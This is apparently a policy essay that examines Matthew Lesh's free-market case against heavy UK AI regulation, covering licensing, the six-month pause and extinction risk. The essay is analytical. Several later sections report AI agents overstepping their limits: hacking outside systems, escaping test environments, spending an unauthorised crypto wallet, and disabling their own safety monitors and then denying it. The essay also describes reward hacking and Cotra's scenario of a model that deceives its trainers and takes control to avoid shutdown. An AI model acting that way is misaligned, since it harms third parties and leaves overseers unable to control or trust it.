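# Matthew Lesh's free-market case against heavy AI regulation in the UK

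## Who Matthew Lesh is and the principle he argues from

Matthew Lesh is a policy analyst and newspaper columnist who has worked in Australia and Britain, mostly for think tanks that favour free markets. In 2023, as governments began to consider special rules for artificial intelligence, he argued that Britain should deal with harms from AI under existing laws. He opposed a new AI regulator, a pause in development, and licensing, which would require developers to get official approval before building or releasing certain AI models. These positions follow from permissionless innovation, a general view of new technology that he had set out four years earlier in a paper about the internet. It holds that people should be free to try new products without prior approval, and that the state should step in only when harm is clear.

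Lesh joined a fast-moving British debate. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. On 29 March 2023 the government published its AI white paper, a plan to have existing regulators apply shared principles to AI, with no new AI regulator. The magazine Dazed called this a light-touch approach and saw something of a U-turn on 12 June, when the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain early access to their models so that it could study the risks. In a speech on 26 October Sunak warned that humanity could lose control of a superintelligent AI, and on 1 and 2 November he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. The European Union was meanwhile negotiating its AI Act, and the New Statesman (2023) warned that the EU and the United States could squeeze Britain between them.

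### Career

Lesh studied at the University of Melbourne and the London School of Economics, worked in digital communications for Australian politicians and founded a mobile app start-up, according to the Adam Smith Institute's *Matthew Lesh, Fellow*. He was a research fellow at the Institute of Public Affairs, an Australian free-market think tank, and published a book on Australian politics in 2018. He moved to London at the end of that year to become head of research at the Adam Smith Institute, the Westminster blog Guido Fawkes reported. The Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA) then hired him as head of public policy from 3 January 2022. By May 2023 he was its director of public policy and communications, and he held that post when he made all his statements on AI that year.

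The IEA describes itself as an educational charity and free market think tank, independent of all political parties. It invites donations from individuals and offers corporate partnerships. In *Tory Climate Policies are ‘Socialist’ Says New Head of Policy*, an article about Lesh's hiring on the climate news site DeSmog, Barnett wrote that the institute had close ties to MPs and had played a significant part in the campaign for a "hard" Brexit.

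Lesh left the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA) to open the London office of Freshwater Strategy, an Australian consultancy. Guido Fawkes noted that people from Lynton Crosby's political consultancy had launched the firm, which sells research and advice to clients who want "a competitive advantage in commercial and political spheres". Lesh probably moved between 23 October 2024, the date of the last post in the IEA's *Matthew Lesh* archive, and 7 January 2025, when he presented the first joint poll by Freshwater and the newspaper City A.M. He kept a tie to the IEA, as City A.M.'s author page, *Matthew Lesh*, also lists him as a public policy fellow there.

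### His statements on AI

Lesh has said little about whether to regulate AI for safety. On 5 May 2023 the IEA released *Should we regulate AI?*, a podcast of just under thirty minutes in which he interviewed the American policy writer Adam Thierer. At the end of that month, in the week when AI company chiefs signed a public statement on the risk of extinction, he wrote an opinion article of about 600 words for City A.M., *Let's be honest, we shouldn't take those predicting the AI doomsday too seriously*, which defended the white paper against the alternatives. His reply to Sunak's October speech, published by the IEA as *AI overregulation risks human progress*, runs to two paragraphs. His article on regulators and innovation, published on the IEA's blog the day before Sunak spoke, is about a bill on digital markets. In a second podcast, on whether AI should be more transparent, he and Carlo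 Cordasco of Alliance Manchester Business School discussed healthcare, finance and the EU AI Act, according to the IEA's description.

The only written account of the Thierer podcast is Thierer's own. In *Should We Regulate AI?*, Thierer (2023) recalled telling Lesh that Britain had positioned itself more smartly than the US or the EU, and that its approach encouraged a better "innovation culture" than the model the Biden administration was then drawing up. They also discussed the fears behind calls for regulation, including lost jobs, privacy, national security and existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects). Thierer does not report Lesh's replies, so the episode is evidence of whom Lesh turned to on the subject, but weak evidence of anything more specific.

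Since 2023, Lesh has written about AI at greater length, but on competition and copyright rather than safety.

### Permissionless innovation

*Safeguarding Progress*, a 2019 briefing paper for the Adam Smith Institute, is Lesh's fullest statement of that principle. He wrote it with Sam Dumitriu and Philip Salter, who both worked for The Entrepreneurs Network, a group that represents founders of new firms. They urged policymakers to let entrepreneurs experiment and to intervene only against "clear, demonstrable harms to the public". At the time, British ministers were preparing the plans that became the Online Safety Act.

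Their main reason is that officials cannot know in advance which inventions will benefit consumers or which business models will be profitable, so they should set general rules and let others experiment. Google, Facebook and Amazon did not need permission to start, though they had to obey the laws that already applied to everyone. They also point to self-interest, since established industries like to invoke unproven risks against newcomers, and large firms can bear compliance costs (what a firm spends on understanding a rule, following it and proving that it does) more easily than start-ups can.

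Lesh and his co-authors also compare the United States with Europe. Over sixty years the United States produced 52 new companies big enough to rank among the world's 500 most valuable, while Europe produced 12. They calculate that, allowing for population, a company of that size was ten times more likely to emerge in America. They attribute part of the gap to European caution about risk and the policies it leads to, but nobody can tell from a count of companies how large that part is. American founders also had a bigger home market in a single language and more investors willing to back them. The three co-authors quote one authority who lists a shortage of risk capital, alongside regulation, among Europe's problems.

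The idea comes from Thierer (2014), whose *Permissionless Innovation* begins with what he called "the permission question": must the creators of a new technology get approval from public officials before they develop and deploy it? He thought people tend to answer yes because they count only the costs they can see. Accidents have victims and make the news, but the opportunity costs of a ban, meaning the benefits the prohibited technology would have brought, are hard to notice because the technology never appears. His example is the internet, which was closed to commercial use until 1989. A 1982 handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that sending email for profit over the ARPAnet, the internet's forerunner, was illegal. No one at the time could have listed the search engines and online shops that the restriction was delaying.

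The example is a good one, and it suits Lesh's case, because when an early website failed, its owner lost some money and somebody else tried again. Trial and error is a sound way to learn if people can survive the errors and undo them, and that has to be shown separately for each technology.

### Who has to prove what

Thierer and Lesh both define their view against the precautionary principle, which holds that a serious possible harm can justify restrictions before it is proven. Permissionless innovation puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a product, who must show that it does harm. The precautionary principle, as Lesh and colleagues describe it, instead requires the innovator to show "an active lack of harm", which is difficult before anyone has tried the product.

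Lesh's paper uses the most demanding version of its opponents' view, as does Thierer, who describes it as the belief that new products should wait until their developers can prove they "will not cause any harms". Hardly any product could meet that standard. But the best-known official wording of the precautionary principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, asks for much less. Governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures. A government could accept that and still let almost every new product go on sale untested. The two principles are therefore less opposed than Lesh's paper suggests, and much of the disagreement is over how much evidence to require, given how serious the harm might be.

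Lesh's version of the principle allows the state to act, but the paper is not quite consistent about what evidence of harm it requires. The Adam Smith Institute's summary lists five principles that Lesh and colleagues recommend. One is to rely on existing law, the common law and competition to solve problems, and another is to adopt "targeted, limited legal measures for truly hard problems based on evidence". "Demonstrable harms" sounds like harm that has already happened, but elsewhere in the paper the test is "a strong and clear case of serious harm to society", which a good forecast might meet. Thierer is inconsistent in the same way. In his preface, a compelling case that an invention *will* bring serious harm is enough to stop it, but a few pages later he wants evidence of "actual, not merely hypothetical, harm". The choice of test matters a great deal for a harm that would arrive all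 at once, but hardly at all for a faulty gadget, because the first injuries soon satisfy both tests.

### An example: medical advice from a chatbot

Suppose a company builds a chatbot that advises people, based on their symptoms, whether to see a doctor. A precautionary regulator would keep it off the market until trial results satisfied it. Meanwhile, people who cannot get an appointment would go without the chatbot's advice, and their loss would not appear in any statistics. Under permissionless innovation, the company would release the chatbot, early users would carry the risk, and the authorities could withdraw it once someone had shown that it was hurting people.

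Thierer discusses a real case of this type. The US Food and Drug Administration had ordered the company 23andMe to stop marketing a $99 home genetic test, and he counted the order among the threats to useful innovation. Lesh drew on medicine too. In his City A.M. article he cited a study of April 2023 in which ChatGPT gave better written medical advice than human doctors, and showed more empathy. On the other side, a post on the BMJ

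 blog site gave a reason for worry. General chatbots are built to please and will answer even when a refusal would be safer, so that hazardous answers are, in the BMJ post's phrase, "not anomalous but anticipated". Both findings can be true. A tool may beat the average doctor on the average question and still give a dangerous answer now and then, and a regulator cares mostly about the second.

The example also shows that waiting for clear harm works only if someone notices the harm. Bad advice given in thousands of private conversations leaves few traces, and a patient who put off seeing a doctor may never connect the delay with the chatbot. In medicine, relying on existing law would also mean relying partly on precaution, because British rules on medical devices already require software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment to meet set standards before it goes on sale.

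The 2019 paper's only sentence on AI concerns liability. Lesh and his co-authors argue that the maker of a 3D printer should not be liable for what customers print, and that the same protection "can and should be expanded" to developers of drones, robots and AI. The comparison suits a tool that carries out its user's instructions better than a chatbot that gives medical advice, because the patient supplies only the question and the company's system composes the answer. The protection is also hard to reconcile with their reliance on the common law, since a court can compensate an injured patient only if somebody is liable. They were, however, writing more than three years before ChatGPT was released.

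### His writing on AI since 2023

In his next substantial article on AI, *CMA's Google crackdown will put the UK's AI revolution on hold* (13 August 2025), Lesh attacked the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, for preparing special controls on Google's search business and for its findings against Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing. The cloud case began in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, and he argued that the regulator was describing a market that huge investment in AI had since remade. He also objected that its new powers let it intervene pre-emptively "at lower evidential standards", an objection that again concerns the burden of proof. He cited Nokia, Myspace and Microsoft's Internet Explorer as past examples of the supposedly unbeatable. Internet Explorer is an awkward example, because competition authorities in America and Europe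 acted against Microsoft, and nobody can be sure that rivals would have won without that intervention.

His longest work on AI followed that December, when Freshwater Strategy's *UK AI at risk* (2025) announced *Permission to learn*, a paper he had written for Onward, a centre-right think tank. The paper is about whether developers may train AI models on copyrighted material without asking. British law has an explicit exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, but only for non-commercial research. Lesh recommends extending it to commercial use, as Japan and Singapore have done. As a second best, he would accept a system in which rights holders can opt out, provided that compliance costs stay low. He rejects an opt-in system, under which developers would need a copyright licence for each work. He argues that they could not get permission from billions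 of sources and would train their models abroad instead, leaving British creators with no fees and British users perhaps without the best models.

Copyright raises the permission question with private owners in place of officials, which makes it a harder case for a free-market writer. A novelist who refuses to license a book is claiming that she owns it, rather than predicting harm to society. Lesh answers that copyright was never a natural property right. He calls it a time-limited privilege, created by law to encourage learning, and quotes the historian Macaulay, who described it in Parliament as a monopoly. Readers who think authors own their work in the ordinary sense will reject this premise, and the economic forecasts in the rest of the paper will not persuade them.

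Lesh writes that the law should apply to a model's output, which a court can compare with the original, and not to its training. This test is consistent with his 2019 position. He concedes that models sometimes produce text or images close to items that recur in their training data, and he expects AI companies to guard against this because of the legal risk. He therefore assumes that companies can be liable for at least some of what their models produce, which would give AI developers less protection than he and his co-authors proposed in 2019.

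The government has not taken his advice so far. Its consultation drew more than 11,500 responses, and the option it first preferred, a commercial exception with an opt-out, met intense criticism. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that ministers have since moved away from that option and expect to gather more information on transparency, licensing and enforcement.

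## Whether warnings of extinction should guide AI policy

Lesh set out his reasons for discounting the risk of extinction in his City A.M. article of May 2023, and he has added little to them since. Without its references to the *Terminator* films, Lesh's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI already brings large benefits and could bring far larger ones, including new cancer drugs and higher productivity.
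2. AI will be disruptive and bad actors will exploit it, as happened with the printing press, the Industrial Revolution and the internet.
3. There is "a lack of plausible scenarios" in which a computer system ends humanity.
4. Policymakers should therefore manage actual risks without sacrificing the benefits.

The conclusion also needs the unstated premise that a danger should not affect policy until somebody can describe a plausible way it could happen. The argument depends mostly on premise 3, because people who fear extinction can accept the first two.

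In October, Lesh responded to Sunak's speech on AI safety in a statement published the same day by the Institute of Economic Affairs. He praised the prime minister for stressing innovation and not rushing to regulate, and warned that too much precaution could deter investment and make Britain "an AI backwater". He cited Prometheus, who gave humanity fire, as a reminder that technology has always been a force for both good and evil. He said safety measures would be necessary "to tackle specific problems as they arise", but fear mongering could destroy a young industry.

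The rebuilding of London illustrates the policy of introducing safety measures for specific problems after they arise. After the Great Fire of 1666, Parliament made Londoners rebuild in brick or stone. The measure worked because Londoners had survived the fire and could follow it.

Lesh's praise left out half of the speech. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, called losing control of AI an unlikely and extreme case, and told people not to lose sleep over it. But he argued that governments had a responsibility to act, because the consequences would be so serious and leading developers had given so many warnings. He would not write laws for a technology the government did not yet fully understand. Instead he announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, building on a £100 million taskforce, because only the companies developing AI were then testing it for safety. Lesh's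 statement does not mention the institute.

### The evidence of benefits

Lesh's main evidence for premise 1 is the April 2023 medical study *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) drew 195 questions at random from a Reddit forum where verified doctors volunteer answers. They put each question to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and showed its answer and the doctor's, unlabelled and in random order, to three health professionals. In 585 evaluations, the professionals preferred the chatbot's answer 78.6% of the time. They rated 78.5% of its answers good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the doctors', and 45.1% empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6%.

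The chatbot's answers were also four times as long as the doctors', averaging 211 words to 52, and the evaluators may have mistaken length for empathy. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at the longest of the doctors' answers, the preference for the chatbot fell to 62%. The evaluators were co-authors of the paper, and they did not check separately for errors or invented facts. No patients rated the answers, and the study did not measure whether the advice improved anyone's health. Ayers and colleagues suggest that chatbots could draft replies for doctors to edit, a more modest claim than Lesh's that ChatGPT gives better written advice than doctors.

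Later studies had mixed results. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, a large online sample also preferred the chatbot, although participants rated answers as more empathetic when they believed a doctor had written them. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, did check for errors. They put to GPT-3.5 70 real medication queries that hospital staff, nearly all of them doctors, had sent to a drug information centre in Hannover. All three evaluators preferred the centre's answers and found more factual mistakes in the chatbot's. Early ChatGPT therefore seems to have done better than volunteers writing short replies online but worse than a specialist service where a senior physician approved each answer before it went out.

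Chatbots have improved since then. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* used ten criteria to compare newer models with doctors' replies on Reddit. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got more than 90% favourable ratings on nine of the ten, and OpenAI's GPT-5 on seven. The doctors' replies got at least 45% unfavourable ratings on nine criteria.

Lesh's other medical example, a paralysed man who walked again, comes from *Walking naturally after spinal cord injury using a brain–spine interface* (Lorach, Galvez and colleagues, 2023). The one participant was 38 and had injured his spinal cord ten years before. An earlier trial of electrical stimulation had enabled him to step with a walker, but he had stopped improving. The team placed electrodes over his brain and used an algorithm to turn his intention to move into stimulation of his spinal cord. With the device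 he climbed stairs and crossed uneven ground, and eventually he could walk with crutches even when it was off.

That result is remarkable, but it is a poor argument against controls on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The algorithm was a specialised statistical model fitted to one man's brain signals. Surgeons implanted the device in a registered clinical trial, where researchers need approval before they operate. Premise 1 is true, so careless regulation would do some harm, but how much depends on which systems the rules cover.

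### The warning and a scenario behind it

A one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 provoked Lesh's article. It reads in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included two winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

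Lesh wrote that developers and experts were urging policymakers to follow their "regulatory diktats". Some had proposed rules elsewhere, but the statement contains no rules or scenarios. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), its preamble said it was meant to open up discussion of risks that people find hard to raise. Lesh joked that the comparison to pandemics and nuclear war was a mistake, since the world's policymakers did not seem to take them very seriously. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, similarly observed that policymakers did not take pandemics very seriously before COVID-19, and concluded that governments should prepare for AI sooner.

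The signatories differed in what they feared. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reports that Hendrycks's list of dangers included people using AI to create bioweapons. *Regulating AI will slow the pace of science* (Durrani, 2023) reports that the astronomer Martin Rees signed although he was less worried about a takeover by a superintelligent machine. Premise 3 does not address bioweapons, because Lesh asks how a computer system could end humanity, not how people might use one to do it.

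In July 2022, ten months before Lesh wrote, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published an essay setting out a detailed scenario in which the AI system itself is the danger. An imaginary company trains a model called Alex to do almost any job a person can do on a computer, and staff reward Alex when its work looks good to them. Because they sometimes misjudge the work, a model that occasionally deceives them earns more reward than one that never does, so training gradually favours deception. Alex has learned enough about its situation to behave well whenever misbehaviour would reduce its reward, so safety tests find little wrong.

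The company then sets many copies of Alex to work on research, including research into better AI, until events move too fast for people to follow. By then the copies no longer gain anything by obeying. People who can retrain them or switch them off are an obstacle to whatever goals training has given them, so the copies take control. Cotra presented this outcome as probable, though not inevitable, if companies race ahead with only basic precautions and nobody develops stronger ones.

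Sceptics can reasonably doubt every step. Training might produce clumsy cheating that people soon notice, and a model that deceives its trainers may have no lasting aims at all. Humans could also lose control of AI without going extinct, although a permanent loss of control would still count as an existential catastrophe. If the scenario has five uncertain steps, and each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the probability of all five is about 3%. Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor, objected more broadly in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023) that extrapolation often does no better than chance.

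These are good reasons to think the scenario unlikely, but premise 3 is a stronger claim. Lesh dismisses every scenario without examining any, though Cotra's is specific enough to debate and partly test. He could defend the weaker premise that no known route to extinction is probable. His conclusion would then depend on how small a chance of extinction a government may ignore, and 3% is not obviously small enough.

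### Whether AI is like the printing press

Sunak also compared AI to the Industrial Revolution and the internet, and the comparison is fair for many harms. Fraud, propaganda and the loss of particular jobs are old problems, and societies have coped with them by changing laws and habits over time. Banning printing to prevent libel, for example, would have done more harm than good.

The record of past technologies is a weaker guide to extinction. If a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so people would find a record of survival whether the danger had been small or fairly large. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without a person directing each step, also differ from a printing press, which does nothing until somebody operates it, because they can choose means that their users never considered. Hendrycks preferred to compare AI with atomic energy, and wanted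 the kind of conversation that nuclear scientists had before they built the bomb. That comparison is also flawed, because AI has thousands of peaceful uses and a bomb has few, so holding AI back would sacrifice far more benefits.

Premise 1 also fits poorly with premise 3. Lesh expects AI to enable mass automation and countless scientific breakthroughs. A paper from his former employer, the Adam Smith Institute (2023), suggested that even systems short of superintelligence could "spur annual economic growth by 30%". Someone who expects machines to soon do most of the world's work has less reason than other people to be sure that those machines could never do catastrophic damage.

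### Acting on a small chance

The usual case for early action is that a measure is worth taking if the reduction in the probability of a disaster, multiplied by the cost of the disaster, is greater than the cost of the measure.

If we count only the 68 million people in Britain and value each life at £2 million, roughly the figure British officials use in judging road safety schemes, *L* is £136 trillion. Sunak's £100 million taskforce would then justify its cost if it cut the chance of extinction by one in 1.4 million. A rule that cost Britain 1% of its national income for a year, about £27 billion, would have to cut the chance by one in 5,000. The argument therefore supports cheap measures, such as testing models, much more strongly than costly ones. The calculation should also include the benefits of AI that Lesh describes, because a rule that delays a cancer drug leads to deaths.

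Nobody knows whether a taskforce cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million, one in a thousand or not at all. If the possible loss is large enough, multiplying it by even a tiny reduction in risk will justify spending almost any sum to prevent any imagined disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary robber who has no weapon but describes stakes so enormous that his victim calculates it is worth handing over his wallet. In *Rules for Robots*, the economist James Broughel, whose free-market position is close to Lesh's, advises policymakers to remember trade-offs and avoid Pascal's mugging.

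His advice is sound when somebody has made up the probability. It has less force against a warning from many of the people building the technology, especially when researchers can test parts of that warning. Experts can be wrong about their own field, but their warning is at least a reason to fund the tests.

Other critics object that focusing on catastrophe distracts governments from the harm AI is already doing, as Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported after the speech. Lesh also wants attention on actual risks, but concern about present harm can just as easily lead to more regulation. In comments published by Oxford Sparks, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute criticised Sunak's reluctance to regulate before the effects of AI were clear, because research had already revealed a great deal about its social and ethical risks. Premise 4 does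 not specify how strict the rules for actual risks should be.

Lesh's policy of addressing problems "as they arise" is workable if small failures come before large ones and somebody notices the small ones in time. Events in 2026 partly test both conditions.

### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology, during an evaluation. The company called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Fortune (2026) reported that one of the models had also escaped its closed test environment on other occasions, though without reaching another company's systems.

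By mid-October OpenAI had listed 19 cases of misbehaviour by its models. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes one model that bypassed access controls on a government website to download 24 years of hospital bed data, and another that spent cryptocurrency from a wallet its testers had not given it. Both models questioned in their written reasoning whether they should do these things, then did them. Bengio suspects that their training caused this. When an automated scoring program misses a successful cheat, it rewards the model, which becomes more likely to cheat again. This is close to the first step of Cotra's scenario.

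In two other cases that month, OpenAI agents disabled monitoring. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reported that on 3 October an agent told not to send messages on a workplace chat app took this as permission to switch off alerts to the security team. In the other case, an agent removed its own monitor while copying code and then denied doing so. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), OpenAI did not count these among its most severe incidents. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that the company thought the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but had no "satisfying explanation".

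None of these incidents shows a route to extinction. In the cases with a known purpose, the agents were trying to finish an assigned task, and nothing in the reports suggests that any of them sought lasting power. The incidents do count against premise 2, because earlier technologies such as the printing press could not break into another firm's premises to finish a job. They also weaken premise 3, because deception and the evasion of monitoring, both of which Cotra's scenario requires, have now happened outside thought experiments, although the later and more doubtful steps have not. The better medical answers from newer models support premise 1 but have no bearing on premise 3.

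Lesh could reply that these were specific problems, which OpenAI tackled as they arose. The company has since strengthened its security and blocked models from accessing the live internet during training and evaluation. The failures have so far been small enough to learn from, so the first of his policy's two conditions has held.

The second has held up less well. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. Staff there saw the message the next day, twelve weeks after the intrusion. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

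## Existing law, licensing or a pause: which AI rules he accepts

Lesh accepts that AI needs rules, but he thinks Britain already has most of them. In his City A.M. article, he wrote that the authorities must enforce existing laws, that developers should build safety features into their products and develop self-governance, and that the AI white paper "charts a sensible path". He rejected the EU's AI Act, Microsoft's proposed licensing system and a six-month pause. He gave each only a few sentences, and his descriptions do not always match the proposals.

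### How the white paper would deal with a harm

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) gave regulators five principles to apply in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to challenge decisions. Regulators had no legal duty to follow them. Ministers expected to add a duty to have "due regard" to them later, unless monitoring showed that the system worked without one. Regulators would look at how people used AI, so they would treat an online clothes shop's customer-service chatbot more lightly than a similar one that helps to diagnose patients.

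One of the white paper's examples is a fictional recruitment agency that uses software to shortlist candidates from their application forms. If the software learned from the decisions of employers who favoured men, it may favour men too. The Equality Act 2010 already covers this kind of discrimination, and data protection law requires the agency to handle applicants' details fairly. Under the white paper, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office would work with the inspectorate for employment agencies on joint guidance, which could cover what the agency should disclose, how to check the software for bias and how a rejected candidate could contest the result. A candidate who suffered discrimination could still bring a claim.

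Hiring discrimination is a good example for Lesh, because the harm is an old one and the law applies without mentioning AI. But it is hard to prove, since a rejected candidate sees only their own rejection and not the pattern. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a chapter from the Centre for the Governance of AI, point out that software can also discriminate through complex stand-ins for sex or race, and that it is unclear whether the developer or the user should be held responsible. They propose updating equality law rather than writing a separate code for AI, a remedy Lesh could accept.

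Ministers were less confident in existing law than Lesh's summary suggests. They conceded that some risks fell into gaps between regulators' remits and that some regulators had little expertise in AI. Road safety law, which relies on licensing human drivers, did not fit self-driving cars. Businesses had also told ministers that the patchwork of existing rules created uncertainty and held back innovation, so a little more central direction would have helped them. The UK government's plan, which Lesh endorsed, included a central team to monitor risks across the economy, including "high impact but low probability" ones such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence, which his article dismissed.

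### The EU AI Act and the "super-AI-regulator"

Lesh praised the white paper for rejecting a "super-AI-regulator", which he called heavy-handed and innovation-stifling, "like the one proposed by the European Union". The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets duties for AI systems according to their level of risk, with separate duties for general-purpose models. No single body enforces it. National authorities enforce most of the rules, and for many products these are the authorities that already check safety. A board of national representatives coordinates them, and an AI Office inside the European Commission supervises general-purpose models. The Commission's 2021 proposal included the national authorities and the board, but not the AI Office.

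Lesh's phrase therefore misdescribes most of the law, though it is more accurate for general-purpose models. Ritchie and colleagues recount that legislators added a category for models that pose "systemic risk", initially defined as those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Only a handful of models then qualified. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). The €15 million ceiling could exceed a small developer's annual revenue, and Lesh worries about this kind of imbalance between small and large companies. But the Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to obtain approval before release, so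 it is less restrictive in that respect than the licensing system Microsoft wanted.

### Microsoft's licensing proposal

Microsoft's *Governing AI*, published on 25 May 2023, a few days before Lesh's article, agrees with him about most uses of AI. If a bank uses AI to decide who gets a mortgage, for example, Microsoft wanted courts and agencies to apply existing discrimination law. It proposed licences, issued by a new agency, for a small number of "highly capable" models and for the data centres that develop and run them. A developer would notify the agency before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous capabilities, have internal and outside experts test it, and monitor it after release. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked the US Congress for licensing the week before Microsoft's paper appeared. Lesh lists Microsoft's requirements accurately but doesn't mention that they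 would apply to only a few models.

Lesh objects that licensing would make the public wait "many months if not years" for something like ChatGPT. His concern is reasonable, since Microsoft's proposal set no deadline for the agency's decision. Thierer's point about unseen costs also suggests that officials would have little reason to hurry. But the testing itself need not take years. Microsoft noted that outside specialists from the Alignment Research Center had already tested whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could evade human oversight.

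Lesh also predicted that licensing would lead to regulatory capture, where regulation comes to serve the firms it regulates, often by keeping out rivals. He expected powerful incumbents to develop "cosy relationships with regulators" while the costs shut out start-ups. Suppose a licence takes a year and £10 million to obtain. A company with sales of £10 billion would spend a thousandth of its revenue and keep selling its older models while it waited, but a start-up with £20 million from investors would spend half its money and have nothing to sell. Mark Zuckerberg conceded the general point about Facebook in 2018, when he said that a larger company "inherently just has the resources" to comply, a remark Nick Gillespie recalled in the libertarian magazine Reason.

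Incumbents can also influence the test. Officials need somebody to explain which models are dangerous and how to check them, and Microsoft offered its "specialized knowledge" to help governments set the threshold and the requirements. Microsoft had an interest in where these were set, because it had built a supercomputer in Iowa exclusively for OpenAI and would have needed licences for its data centres. A government would be unwise to let the company draft the rule, even though a rule that suits Microsoft might still be a good one.

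The objection is weaker for start-ups that build products on somebody else's model, because they would need no licence. The firms at risk are the few well-funded challengers trying to train a frontier model. They matter because they are the most likely source of competition for OpenAI and Google. If the threshold for needing a licence is a fixed amount of computing, smaller firms will cross it as chips improve. Ritchie and colleagues suggest a moving threshold that covers models trained with at least a tenth of the computing used for the largest model at the time. That would spare smaller firms, though a serious challenger would still have to deal with the regulator.

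### The six-month pause

Lesh misdescribed the open letter that Elon Musk signed when he wrote that Musk and others had called for "a pause of all AI development for six months". The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and it states that this "does not mean a pause on AI development in general". It called on governments to impose a moratorium only if the laboratories did not quickly agree to one. Another signatory, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, soon became head of the British government's AI taskforce.

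A pause would have postponed later and better chatbots, but ChatGPT would have stayed available and people could have gone on building medical tools with it. This weakens Lesh's argument about lost benefits. He had better reason to worry about the conditions for ending the pause. The signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", with safety protocols that made systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Nobody knew how to meet that standard in 2023, so six months could easily have become several years.

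### Whether controls would drive AI underground or abroad

Lesh's main argument against a pause is that it would fail. He wrote that policymakers are "largely powerless to resist the march of AI", and that trying to do so would lead to underground open-source systems in the West and "a free kick to China and Russia".

Training a frontier model in secret would be very difficult, because it takes a data centre large enough for a government to find. Ritchie and colleagues calculate that the computing used for the most capable models grew 786 million-fold between 2010 and May 2024, and they suggest regulating models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second would need almost 8,000 years to do that many, so finishing in three months would take about 32,000 chips. The largest AI data centre in operation, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had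 an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity*.

Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which Lesh calls "open source", and no government can recall the copies. In late 2026 such models are only some months behind the best closed ones. The Rundown AI reported that December, in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, that Amazon's open-weight model Ergo passed 65% of tasks on the company's own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%. Amazon does not work underground, and a government could forbid it to publish the next version. Lesh's prediction is therefore plausible for people who run or adapt existing models, but not for the large training runs that the open letter was about. Open-weight models are also a problem for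 his own policy of enforcing the law after a harm appears, which works badly when nobody can withdraw the product.

His warning about China has more force against a pause by the West alone. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and a six-month pause might use up most of the lead that American companies still hold. However, a shortage of chips limits how far China could exploit a pause. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of the country's largest AI sites had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Russia is a much weaker competitor. The Future of Life Institute letter asked for a verifiable pause that included "all key actors". Such a pause would have met his objection in principle, but the letter did not explain how to bring Chinese laboratories in.

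Lesh ends his article by suggesting that the real danger to humanity may be people who seek to regulate AI "out of existence". This conflicts with his claim that policymakers are largely powerless. He could reconcile the two by saying that a government can drive AI out of its own country but cannot stop it elsewhere. That is a reasonable worry about British jobs and investment, but not a danger to humanity, because the rest of the world would still have the technology.

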